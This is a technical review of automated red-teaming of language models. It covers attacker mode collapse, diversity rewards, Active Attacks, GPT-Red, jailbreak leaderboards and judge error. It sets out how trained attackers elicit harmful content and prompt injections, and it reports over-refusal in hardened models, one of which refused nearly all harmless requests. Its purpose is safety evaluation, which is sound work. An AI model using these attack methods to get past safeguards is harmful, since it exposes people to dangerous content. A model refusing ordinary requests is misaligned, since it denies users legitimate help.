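Suppose an attacker has two approaches to eliciting a behaviour. Approach A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and approach B 50 per cent, and the attacker picks A with probability q. Its average success rate is 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1. B is nearly as good and might still work after the developer has blocked A, but the objective doesn't reward keeping it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that collapse can happen even when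 the approaches are equally good. An approach that the attacker happens to neglect early on gets less practice and falls further behind.

Most training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which slows this process. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the distribution of prompts that training with such a penalty aims for:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β).

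Here p_ref(x) is the chance that the starting model writes prompt x, R(x) is the prompt's average reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by exp((0.6 − 0.5)/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01, at which point B has effectively disappeared. A strong penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may rarely succeed.

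In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured how severe collapse can be. They trained several attackers against a small Qwen model, took 1,024 prompts from each and grouped the successful ones by meaning. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded with 92 per cent of its prompts, but the successes fell into only three groups. The attackers could choose their own subjects, so the low count reflects lost coverage as well as lost variety.

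Assigning a subject does not always prevent either loss. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker a different request to rewrite each time. After training against a fixed target, the attacker kept turning unrelated requests into prompts about disinformation campaigns. When a language model sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, it put 86.3 per cent of them under one tactic. The reward checked that a harmful request was still harmful after rewriting, but not that it kept its subject. A separate rubric for each behaviour would have penalised the change of subject.

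One form of collapse can also occur without the other. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker three times and measured the distance in meaning between its prompts for the same behaviour. By the end of training, this distance had fallen to 61–63 per cent of the untrained attacker's. A developer looking only at coverage and success would have missed the decline, because the attacker still wrote valid prompts for all 26 test behaviours and its success rate on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

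In two of Tava's three runs, variety first rose, to 1.4 and 1.7 times the untrained level, and in all three it stayed at or above three-quarters of that level until nearly halfway through. A tester could therefore save copies of the attacker during training and use the earlier ones alongside the last.

Variety is also easy to mismeasure when there are many behaviours. The usual method converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, found that this similarity depends mostly on the subject. In one of their comparisons, pairs of prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. By this measure, an attacker that put 48 different requests into one template would appear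 highly varied. Tava avoided the problem by comparing each prompt only with others for the same behaviour.

### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. Song and colleagues add two bonuses to the reward for success. The first goes to attacks that use strategies that are rare among the other attempts in the same group. The second goes to attacks whose content differs from the rest after mathematically removing the influence of the topic. An attack must pass a threshold of effectiveness to earn either bonus, since otherwise the attacker could collect them for unusual prompts that don't work.

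The resulting attacker got a small Llama model to comply with 98.8 per cent of the harmful requests on a standard list within ten attempts each, and scored about twice as high for variety as the other attacker with similar success. Against three stronger commercial models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best of the other attackers. The strategies that worked best differed from model to model, so an attacker that relied on one strategy could easily have missed the main weakness of some models.

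Variety bonuses work only if they reward new strategies. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that attackers could earn ordinary variety bonuses by rewording a few strategies. Its method keeps a record of strategies already found and rewards successful attacks that the record does not cover. The record has to keep old strategies, or the attacker can drop one and later earn the bonus again by returning to it.

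Kwon and colleagues change the objective instead. They use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Approaches with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 should then appear in a ratio of 1.2 to 1. In practice the standard version is unstable, because it has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts, and in their tests its successes fell into only about 18 groups. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs. For prompts x₁ and x₂, training aims for

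p(x₁)/p(x₂) = R(x₁)/R(x₂),

in which the total cancels out. With this change and some filtering of unreliable rewards, the attacker produced 134 groups of successful attacks and still succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The filtering was essential. The judge gave gibberish a small positive score, and without a check on fluency the attacker learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks at all.

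### Changing the target

Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues (ICML 2026), makes old attacks stop working. The attacker trains against the target in the usual way, and the researchers save the prompts that succeed. They then train the target to refuse those prompts, reset the attacker to its starting state, and begin again. Easy weaknesses disappear in the early rounds, so later attackers have to find harder ones. The researchers reset the attacker because one that has already specialised might keep trying variations of its old approach. After the last round, they train a final version of the target on attacks from all the rounds.

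Yun and colleagues tested the method on four small open models and used a GFlowNet to train the attacker. Models hardened with Active Attacks resisted an average of 99.7 per cent of prompts from the study's attackers, compared with 91.0 per cent for models hardened with the GFlowNet alone and 39.6 per cent for models with no extra training. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. The repeated retraining added 78 minutes, or about 6 per cent, to a 22.5-hour run.

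The most quoted result for Active Attacks is an improvement in "cross-attack success" from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent, a gain of more than 400 times. The two rates come from different tests. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a model hardened with the GFlowNet alone, while prompts from the GFlowNet alone succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against a model hardened with Active Attacks. This is good evidence that Active Attacks found weaknesses the other method had missed, but no attacker became 400 times as successful. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.07 is close to zero.

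The attacker in these experiments received no list of behaviours, and a general safety classifier scored its prompts. Active Attacks therefore mainly improved coverage of harm categories. The GFlowNet alone kept rewording one kind of question about privacy, while Active Attacks produced prompts across categories such as violence and hate. A tester who assigns behaviours one by one already keeps the attacker from settling on one category, but could still use the method to make it find more ways to elicit each behaviour.

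Liu and colleagues update the target continuously through self-play, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and each role learns from every exchange. No tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of the attacks under self-play, while a single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent when the attacker was trained against a fixed target.

Tava's attacker lost variety even though its target was also learning, probably because the target did not keep up. The attacker's success rate rose from about 4 per cent of training attempts at the start to 40 per cent by the end, so training put little pressure on it to change its approach. Liu and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, became less successful as the defender improved, so it had to keep changing. Retraining the target probably preserves variety only if it blocks the approach the attacker uses most.

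### Several specialists or one generalist

Several attackers together might find a wider range of attacks than any single one. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, using a grid of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play or technical terms. They train four attackers and assign each a share of the styles, which they periodically reassign according to which attacker uses each style most. At every step, an attacker receives a category and a style, and its reward is the product of three probabilities: that the reply belongs to the category, that the prompt uses the style, and that the reply is unsafe. An unsafe reply in the wrong category therefore gets almost no reward, which prevents the exploit that Beutel and colleagues' attackers found when their reward averaged two scores.

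Each specialist still has to cover all 14 categories, so each is itself a multi-behaviour attacker. Wang and colleagues divided the work by style rather than by behaviour because a style usually carries over fairly easily from one category to another.

The team filled 96 to 98 per cent of the 154 cells in the grid, depending on the target, while a single GFlowNet attacker filled 74 to 80 per cent. A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a successful attack, because any prompt of the right category and style can fill it. The average safety score across the grid was between 0.61 and 0.85 for the team and between 0.50 and 0.66 for the single attacker, where 1 means certainly unsafe and empty cells count as zero. The team's advantage remained when a different model relabelled the styles.

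It is unclear how much of this advantage came from having several attackers, because the team members were told which category and style to aim for and the single GFlowNet attacker was not. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an attacker on examples labelled with category and style, without any reinforcement learning, and it filled 75 to 83 per cent of the grid, at least as much as the GFlowNet attacker. On the one target where they tested adding more specialists, going from two to eight raised coverage only from 96 to 98 per cent. Their main comparisons do not include a single attacker trained by reinforcement learning with the same instructions as the team, which would have settled the question.

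The attackers were also built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that may have struggled to learn 11 styles at once. Song and colleagues used a much larger model and got a wide range of strategies from a single attacker, though they did not test it against the team. Training a separate attacker for each behaviour can also fail, since many of those trained by Burzyński and colleagues never stopped refusing the task. A sensible default is to train one attacker that receives both a behaviour and a strategy, and to add a specialist for any strategy it fails to learn.

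### GPT-Red

OpenAI built one generalist attacker, GPT-Red. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, self-play against a single target often made the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against targets that did not learn also made collapse more likely, and it produced attackers that did worse on unfamiliar models.

The solution was to use a population of target models with different strengths. If one model resists an approach that works on another, the attacker does better by testing each model for its own weaknesses. GPT-Red can do this because it tries draft attacks on the target first. A further check rejects attacks that break the rules of the scenario, for example by altering a file that a real intruder could not reach.

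Self-play also seems to have added to the attacker's skills without erasing old ones. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and target throughout training and played them against one another. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, including old ones. The evidence that the attacks are varied is weaker, because Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's attacks as strongly diverse after reading them but don't report a count of distinct attacks, whereas Kwon and colleagues do.

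Most of the published evaluation of GPT-Red concerns prompt injection, not requests for prohibited content. Its training did include jailbreaks on subjects such as self-harm and biological, chemical and cyber risks, but Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less practice at these and that they plan to add more. The vending machine and data theft tests both used prompt injection, as did its best-known result, on scenarios from a 2025 contest. *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of those scenarios and human contestants in 13 per cent. Access to the target explains part of that gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the target first.

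### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red to attack the finished model in the contest scenarios, which they had kept out of training. GPT-Red's average success rate was below 4 per cent, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison. The test left out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would probably do worse. An attacker who kept trying could still succeed. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance, 17 attempts would give even odds of at least one success.

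GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks selected to be difficult. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, and everything involving coding agents. The model resisted between just over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of attacks in these tests. Scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100 per cent, but the results at the lower end still show a serious weakness.

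The model could have achieved such results by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI tested for unnecessary refusals and reports that the model's general abilities were unaffected. Still, GPT-Red generated the training attacks and was also the main attacker used to test the model, so an attacker that uses different methods might find more weaknesses. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the contest, but people had written those for older models and could not adapt them to this one.

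It's also hard to say how much of the improvement over earlier models came from GPT-Red, because successive models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment on simpler tasks supports the idea that some of it did. Targets trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster than targets trained against fixed attackers, and ended up more robust.

### Whether defences carry over

A hardened model is most useful if it also resists attacks and behaviours that its developers did not think of. Kwon and colleagues tested resistance to unforeseen attacks by training copies of one target to refuse the attacks found by different methods, then attacking every copy with every method. The table shows how often two of the attackers succeeded. Rainbow Teaming is an older method that fills a fixed grid of topics and styles with prompts, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker trained on several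 other models.

| Source of the attacks the target learned to refuse | Success of the standard GFlowNet attacker | Success of the Stable-GFlowNet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Standard GFlowNet | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Training a model on one attacker's attacks sometimes protected it well against other attackers. Training on attacks from the standard GFlowNet, which had found about 18 groups, cut the success of another GFlowNet attacker with 134 groups by about three-quarters. But the number of groups did not predict the amount of protection. Jailbreak-R1 had found about 75 groups and Rainbow Teaming 33, yet both gave less protection than the standard GFlowNet. The two GFlowNet attackers started from the same model, so the protection may have carried over because their attacks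 were similar. A defence may therefore look broader than it is if developers test it only against attackers closely related to the one that supplied the training data.

The defences can also carry over to other targets. Yun and colleagues took 1,024 prompts found against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and used them to harden nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. All nine then resisted at least 97 per cent of attacks. When hardened with prompts from the GFlowNet alone, some models resisted less than 65 per cent.

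Both studies hardened the target by teaching it to refuse, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Yun and colleagues checked that one hardened model kept its general knowledge and reasoning, but their tests contain few requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. Liu and colleagues show that one existing defence almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but cut its compliance with harmless requests from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. To avoid this, their own method has the attacker disguise harmless requests as suspicious ones, and penalises the defender for refusing them.

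The best defence figures also come from replaying prompts written for the original target against the hardened one. Attackers that can adapt succeed more often. On their largest model, Liu and colleagues' training cut the success rate of one method, which keeps revising its prompt, from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. A method that plans attacks over several conversation turns still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76.

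These experiments changed the attacks but did not leave out a category of behaviour, so they can't show whether training on fraud, for example, protects against requests about weapons. Joad and colleagues found a common core in different kinds of refusal, which gives some reason to expect partial protection. A direct test would harden a target against nine of ten categories of request, then train a new attacker on the tenth. It would also need harmless questions on the tenth subject, to check whether the target had started refusing those too.

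The closest existing evidence is that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks on software agents, which it had not met in that training. But prompt injection may be an unusually favourable case. A model can resist most of it by following one rule, to ignore instructions from sources that have no authority over it, whether the attacker wants to steal a file or cancel an order. No comparable rule covers prohibited content, where the model has to judge whether each answer would be dangerous. FAR.AI did not find a cheap universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model also had other safety training, which could explain the result.

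## How measuring many behaviours differs from measuring one

Suppose two attackers try to elicit the same ten behaviours. The first succeeds 90 per cent of the time on five of them and 10 per cent on the other five. The second succeeds half the time on each of the ten. Both average 50 per cent, so they would look equal in a paper that published only averages.

| | Uneven attacker | Even attacker |
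|---|---|---|
| Average success on one try | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of eliciting all ten, one try each | 0.0006% | 0.1% |
| Average success within 20 tries | 94% | over 99.99% |
| Chance of eliciting all ten, 20 tries each | 52% | over 99.99% |

The even attacker is about 165 times as likely to elicit all ten behaviours on the first try, although both are very unlikely to do so. With 20 tries at each behaviour, the even attacker almost always elicits all ten. The uneven attacker is nearly certain to elicit its five easy behaviours and has an 88 per cent chance of eliciting each hard one, so it elicits all ten only about half the time. A third attacker that always succeeded on five behaviours and never on the rest would also average 50 per cent, but it would never elicit more than five, however many tries it had.

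Putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula doesn't recover these differences. The formula gives both attackers over 99.99 per cent success within 20 tries, but the uneven attacker actually averages 94 per cent. Using the average overstates success whenever behaviours differ in difficulty, because extra tries add little on the easy ones.

Averaging over training runs causes the same problem. Burzyński and colleagues trained three PRBO attackers on one behaviour against Gemma, which averaged a 9.8 per cent success rate on a single try. Applying the formula to that average gives 96 per cent within 32 tries. The published figure is 37.5 per cent, because nearly all the successes came from one of the three attackers.

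Publishing the counts for each behaviour and each run avoids the problem. If c of m recorded attempts succeeded, the chance that k attempts drawn from them include at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Limbach and colleagues use this version because the simpler formula, applied to an observed success rate, comes out slightly too low on average. For 2 successes in 256 attempts, it gives a pass@32 of 23.5 per cent, against 22.2 per cent from the simpler formula.

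### Choices behind the average

Testers often want hard behaviours on their list, since easy ones can't show whether a new method helps. One way to find them is to keep the behaviours that an untrained attacker failed to elicit. Burzyński and colleagues could do this safely because they had made about 5,100 attempts at each behaviour. With only ten attempts, the attacker would fail to elicit about a third of the behaviours with a true success rate of 10 per cent, and these would be listed as apparently impossible. On the next test, the attacker would elicit them about 10 per cent of the time even if training had not helped, and the tester might credit the training. Measuring the untrained attacker again on fresh attempts would prevent this mistake.

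Some requests are harmful only because of the purpose they state. An attack that drops the purpose can get a legitimate answer and still count as a success. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such requests from *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report comparing commercial models. Two outside experts rated each of 180 technical requests, partly on whether rewording could make it sound harmless, and the team revised those that failed. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses. Success rates in those two domains may therefore include a few legitimate answers, although the models refused nearly all of these requests when asked plainly.

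A plain average counts every behaviour equally, so a list of eight drugs and two pathogens mostly tests refusals about drugs. Refusals may also be much stronger on one subject than the other. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. An average over both would mostly reflect how many of each were on the list. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results separately for each category of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

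Similar behaviours also carry less information than their number suggests. If the results for n behaviours have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated behaviours. For 39 held-out behaviours, this comes to about eight if ρ is 0.1 and about two if ρ is 0.5. Making more attempts at each behaviour doesn't help. A list whose items differ mainly in the substance they name could easily have a high ρ. Timm and colleagues make a related correction when they count attacks, so that ten working jailbreaks built from nearly the same parts count as little more than one.

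A limit of 200 tries can mean 20 tries at each of ten behaviours, or it can mean that the attacker stops trying a behaviour after its first success and uses the remaining tries on the others. The uneven attacker in the example has a 52 per cent chance of eliciting all ten behaviours under the first rule. Under the second, it needs about 56 tries on average and has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finishing within 200. Although the second rule is closer to what a real attacker would do, the first is better for measurement because it gives the tester an equally large sample for every behaviour.

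Test budgets usually leave out the attacker's training attempts, which can number in the tens of thousands. Making these attempts may be the hardest part for an outsider. For example, OpenAI suspended the account Limbach and colleagues were using during preliminary experiments, even though they had research access for red teaming.

A tester measures the gain from training by subtracting a baseline, and there are several to choose from. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times with no attack, to imitate someone who simply keeps asking. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. Both baselines suit claims about the target, but behaviour transfer should be measured against an attacker that is merely willing to attack.

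Even with the right baseline, the gain depends heavily on the number of tries. The table compares an untrained attacker that succeeds on 1% of tries with a trained one that succeeds on 5%.

| Tries at the behaviour | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 46 points |
| 512 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 0.6 points |

The attackers are the same in every row. A researcher could honestly report that training had almost no effect or a very large one.

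The score that counts as success also affects the measured gain from training. In Limbach and colleagues' experiment, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the gain on held-out behaviours from about 33 percentage points to about 13, because the untrained method already succeeds on 86 per cent of them at the lower threshold. They also propose a measure that averages over every threshold and every number of tries, which training raises from about 0.63 to 0.81. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it's harder to interpret, since a score of 0.81 could come from frequent mild answers or from rarer severe ones.

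### One attack for a whole set of questions

AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute often look for universal jailbreaks, which is a stricter standard than average success. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently draws out harmful and accurate information, and so helps someone through a process that needs many exchanges with the model, which a single toxic remark would not do. The reasoning is that a person trying to make a weapon would have many questions, and if a prompt worked for only one, they would have to find another for the next.

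FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if that single attack succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. The result can differ greatly from average success. Suppose a trained attacker writes ten prompts for ten questions, and each prompt works only on its own question. The attacker has elicited every behaviour, but it has not found a universal jailbreak, because each prompt works on only 10 per cent of the questions. Now suppose one template works on 58 of 72 chemical requests and on none of 288 requests in four other domains. The template is universal for chemistry, where it succeeds on 81 per cent of requests, although its average over all the requests is only 16 per cent.

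A trained attacker can have a high average success rate without finding a universal jailbreak. It can still be dangerous, because anyone who has it can use it to write a new prompt for each question. The universal standard is a good measure of the danger from prompts that people copy and share, but success on held-out behaviours is a better measure of the danger from the attacker itself.

The distinction had practical consequences in June 2026. The US Commerce Department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, after researchers at Amazon got the model to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The security company F5 (2026) reports that Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after a fix for the jailbreak, according to the AI Safety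 Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak, though a model can pass this kind of test and still fail on a few questions.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its leaderboard on 29 July 2026. Timm and colleagues built the attacks by breaking publicly known jailbreaks into components, adding a few of their own for a total of 67, and writing software to recombine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they tested 1,000 random ones and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The questions were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

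Testing every attack on every request would have been impractical, so each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, it was tested on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tested on all 72. An attack that then succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 counted as universal for that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
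|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be an artifact of the method. The finer details depend more on how FAR.AI chose to count.

This table counts an attack if it is universal in at least one of the five domains, so testing a model in another domain can raise its count but never lower it. In the technical report, neither the random nor the expert-built attacks included a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, the domain where a success might matter most. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives the impression that $58 buys an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain, but the report doesn't support that.

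Costs for single domains also depend on the formula. In the announcement, the cost for Grok 4.5 in cyber is $24, its lowest in any domain. That figure is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would pay to find and confirm one jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. By that estimate, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which they found any jailbreaks. The models rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is much safer to quote than the dollar figures.

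If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such attacks are. Among 100 million combinations, that still allows for up to about 300,000 universal attacks. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore best read as evidence of how long a random search would take to find one.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that improve by repeatedly querying the target, because of their cost. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. The attackers in this field learn from the target's responses to repeated queries, so a high leaderboard rank is weak evidence of how well a model would hold up against an attacker trained against that model.

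### When the judge is wrong

All these measures rely on automated judges, which can disagree. In Burzyński and colleagues' study, agreement between judges ranged from 77.7 to 89.6 per cent. At 77.7 per cent agreement, the success rates that two judges report could differ by up to 22.3 percentage points, or be identical if the disagreements cancelled out. Even the original judge's scores varied when it repeated the task, because the services that ran it apparently ignored a setting meant to keep the scores constant.

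Agreement between judges looks better when successes are rare. Two judges that each accepted 5 per cent of replies at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Timm and colleagues' human labellers reached a kappa of 0.80 when two of them labelled the same replies.

Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong, so human checks are more informative. In a check by Limbach and colleagues, one team member labelled replies that the judge had accepted, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. The largest error, an overstatement of 213 per cent, concerned the untrained attack method against the model with circuit breakers. The method succeeded on 36.7 per cent of behaviours according to the judge, but on 11.7 per cent according to the human labels.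 These rates match 22 and 7 behaviours out of 60.

That figure doesn't mean the trained attacker's results were three times too high. An error in the untrained method's score inflates the baseline, which makes training look less useful than it was. The labeller also saw only accepted replies, so the check could lower a success rate but not raise it.

Even rare mistakes by the judge could cause this error, because a single wrongly accepted reply is enough to count a behaviour as elicited. With 128 attempts at each of 60 behaviours, the judge accepted 65 replies, less than 1 per cent. A judge that wrongly accepts one in 200 failed replies has a 47 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 512, though the same error rate would hardly change pass@1.

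Limbach and colleagues correct for false alarms by estimating p, the share of replies accepted by the judge that are really harmful. A behaviour with K accepted replies counts as 1 − (1 − p)^K of a success. If p is 0.3, one accepted reply counts as 0.3 and ten count as 0.97. This works if the judge's mistakes are independent and equally common for every behaviour. If the judge applies the wrong criterion to one behaviour, all ten accepted replies may be harmless, and the corrected score will still be close to 1.

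Timm and colleagues measured how much an automated judge's errors vary by domain. Five members of FAR.AI's red team, none of them specialists in the subjects, labelled 600 replies. The judge missed 33.3 per cent of the real successes in biology but only 11.4 per cent in cyber. It wrongly accepted 7.6 per cent of failed replies in chemistry and none in biology. Overall, it agreed with the labels on 86 per cent of replies at first and 89 per cent after a second round of labelling, which could only raise agreement because it covered only the disagreements.

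If the judge misses a third of real successes in biology, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67 per cent and usually fall short of the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. That might help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model. But the same calculation gives 73 per cent for explosives, which is also below the threshold, and the search did find universal jailbreaks there for both of the weaker models. The judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is strong, so the biology result may be more reliable than the calculation suggests.

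Errors that vary by behaviour can also look like transfer. If the true success rate is t, the judge reports

t × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − t) × false-alarm rate.

If an attacker's true success rate were 50 per cent in both biology and chemistry, Timm and colleagues' figures imply that its measured rate would be 33 per cent in biology and 44 per cent in chemistry. An attacker trained on biology and tested on chemistry would therefore appear to do better on the new behaviours, even though its true success rate was the same.

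Comparing the attacker before and after training removes this illusion if the judge's error rates stay the same. A true gain of 30 points would then appear as 20 in biology and 22 in chemistry, and a true gain of zero would appear as zero. But training changes the replies that the judge scores, so the judge's error rates may change too.

Suppose an untrained attacker gets the target to answer in 10 per cent of attempts, and training raises this to 80 per cent. Every answer is too vague to be useful, so the true success rate is zero both before and after training. The judge rejects all refusals but wrongly accepts 5 per cent of vague answers about the trained behaviours and 30 per cent of those about the held-out ones. Measured success then rises from 0.5 to 4 per cent on the trained behaviours and from 3 to 24 per cent on the held-out ones. Even after the researcher subtracts the baseline,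 the attacker appears to have gained 21 points on behaviours it never practised.

To rule this out, people who know the subject would have to grade replies from before and after training, for trained and held-out behaviours, including replies that the judge rejected. The samples can't be very small. Timm and colleagues' miss rate for biology is based on 60 real successes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 23 to 46 per cent. Grading that many replies for each of 47 behaviours would take a lot of work, so most researchers would have to pool similar behaviours.

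### Publishing the spread of results

Later papers usually quote an attack's success rate from its best setting. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) proposes that researchers publish the success rate for every setting they tried, with two summary figures. One is the gap between the best and the average setting, divided by the best. It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The other is union coverage, the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds.

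The idea was tested on two existing attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, using 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompts after seeing the target model's replies. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target model an invented code and then makes the request in that code.

| Attack and target | Settings tried | Best setting | Average setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
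| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

On the last line, a developer who saw only the best figure would think the attack threatened 17 per cent of the requests, but some version of it worked on 43 per cent.

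Maple and colleagues agree that researchers should keep reporting the figure for the best setting, which might seem to be the one that matters because a real attacker would use that setting. But they argue that an attacker can also try several settings, and the best figure doesn't show how much that would add. Ordinary tables of results by setting don't show it either, because they leave out which requests each setting elicited.

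Union coverage rises with the number of tries as well as with the variety of settings. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's three prompt templates together reached 88 per cent, against 69 per cent for the best one alone, but using all three also meant three tries at each request instead of one. If every request had a 69 per cent chance of success on each try, three tries with the best template would reach 97 per cent. The real figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but Maple and colleagues don't report it, so we can't tell how much of the extra coverage came from using different templates.

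The gap between the best and average results depends on how many poor settings the researchers include. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the gap is 0.80 over all 36 settings but 0.19 over the six that share the best value of one parameter. Researchers could therefore make an attack look more consistent by leaving out settings they expect to fail. The full table is more useful than either summary, and publishing it takes almost no extra work because the tests have already been run.

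The proposal suits trained attackers at least as well. Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 PRBO settings on one behaviour, and the gap between the best and average results was 0.94. They published the whole table, so readers can see how much the result depended on tuning. The equivalent for an attacker trained on many behaviours is a table with a row for each behaviour and a column for each training run and setting.

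### What a sound result should report

- Every behaviour on the list, how the researchers chose it, and any they dropped.
- The number of attempts and successes for each behaviour in each training run, so that readers can calculate pass@k and apply their own weights.
- Whether unused tries could move from one behaviour to another, and how many tries the attacker made in training.
- Separate results for trained behaviours, held-out behaviours from the same categories, and behaviours from categories absent from training.
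- The same results for an attacker that merely accepts the task, with the same number of tries.
- The largest share of the behaviours that any single prompt or template elicits.
- The judge's misses and false alarms for each kind of behaviour, from human grading of both accepted and rejected replies.
- Results for all the settings tried, including those that failed.
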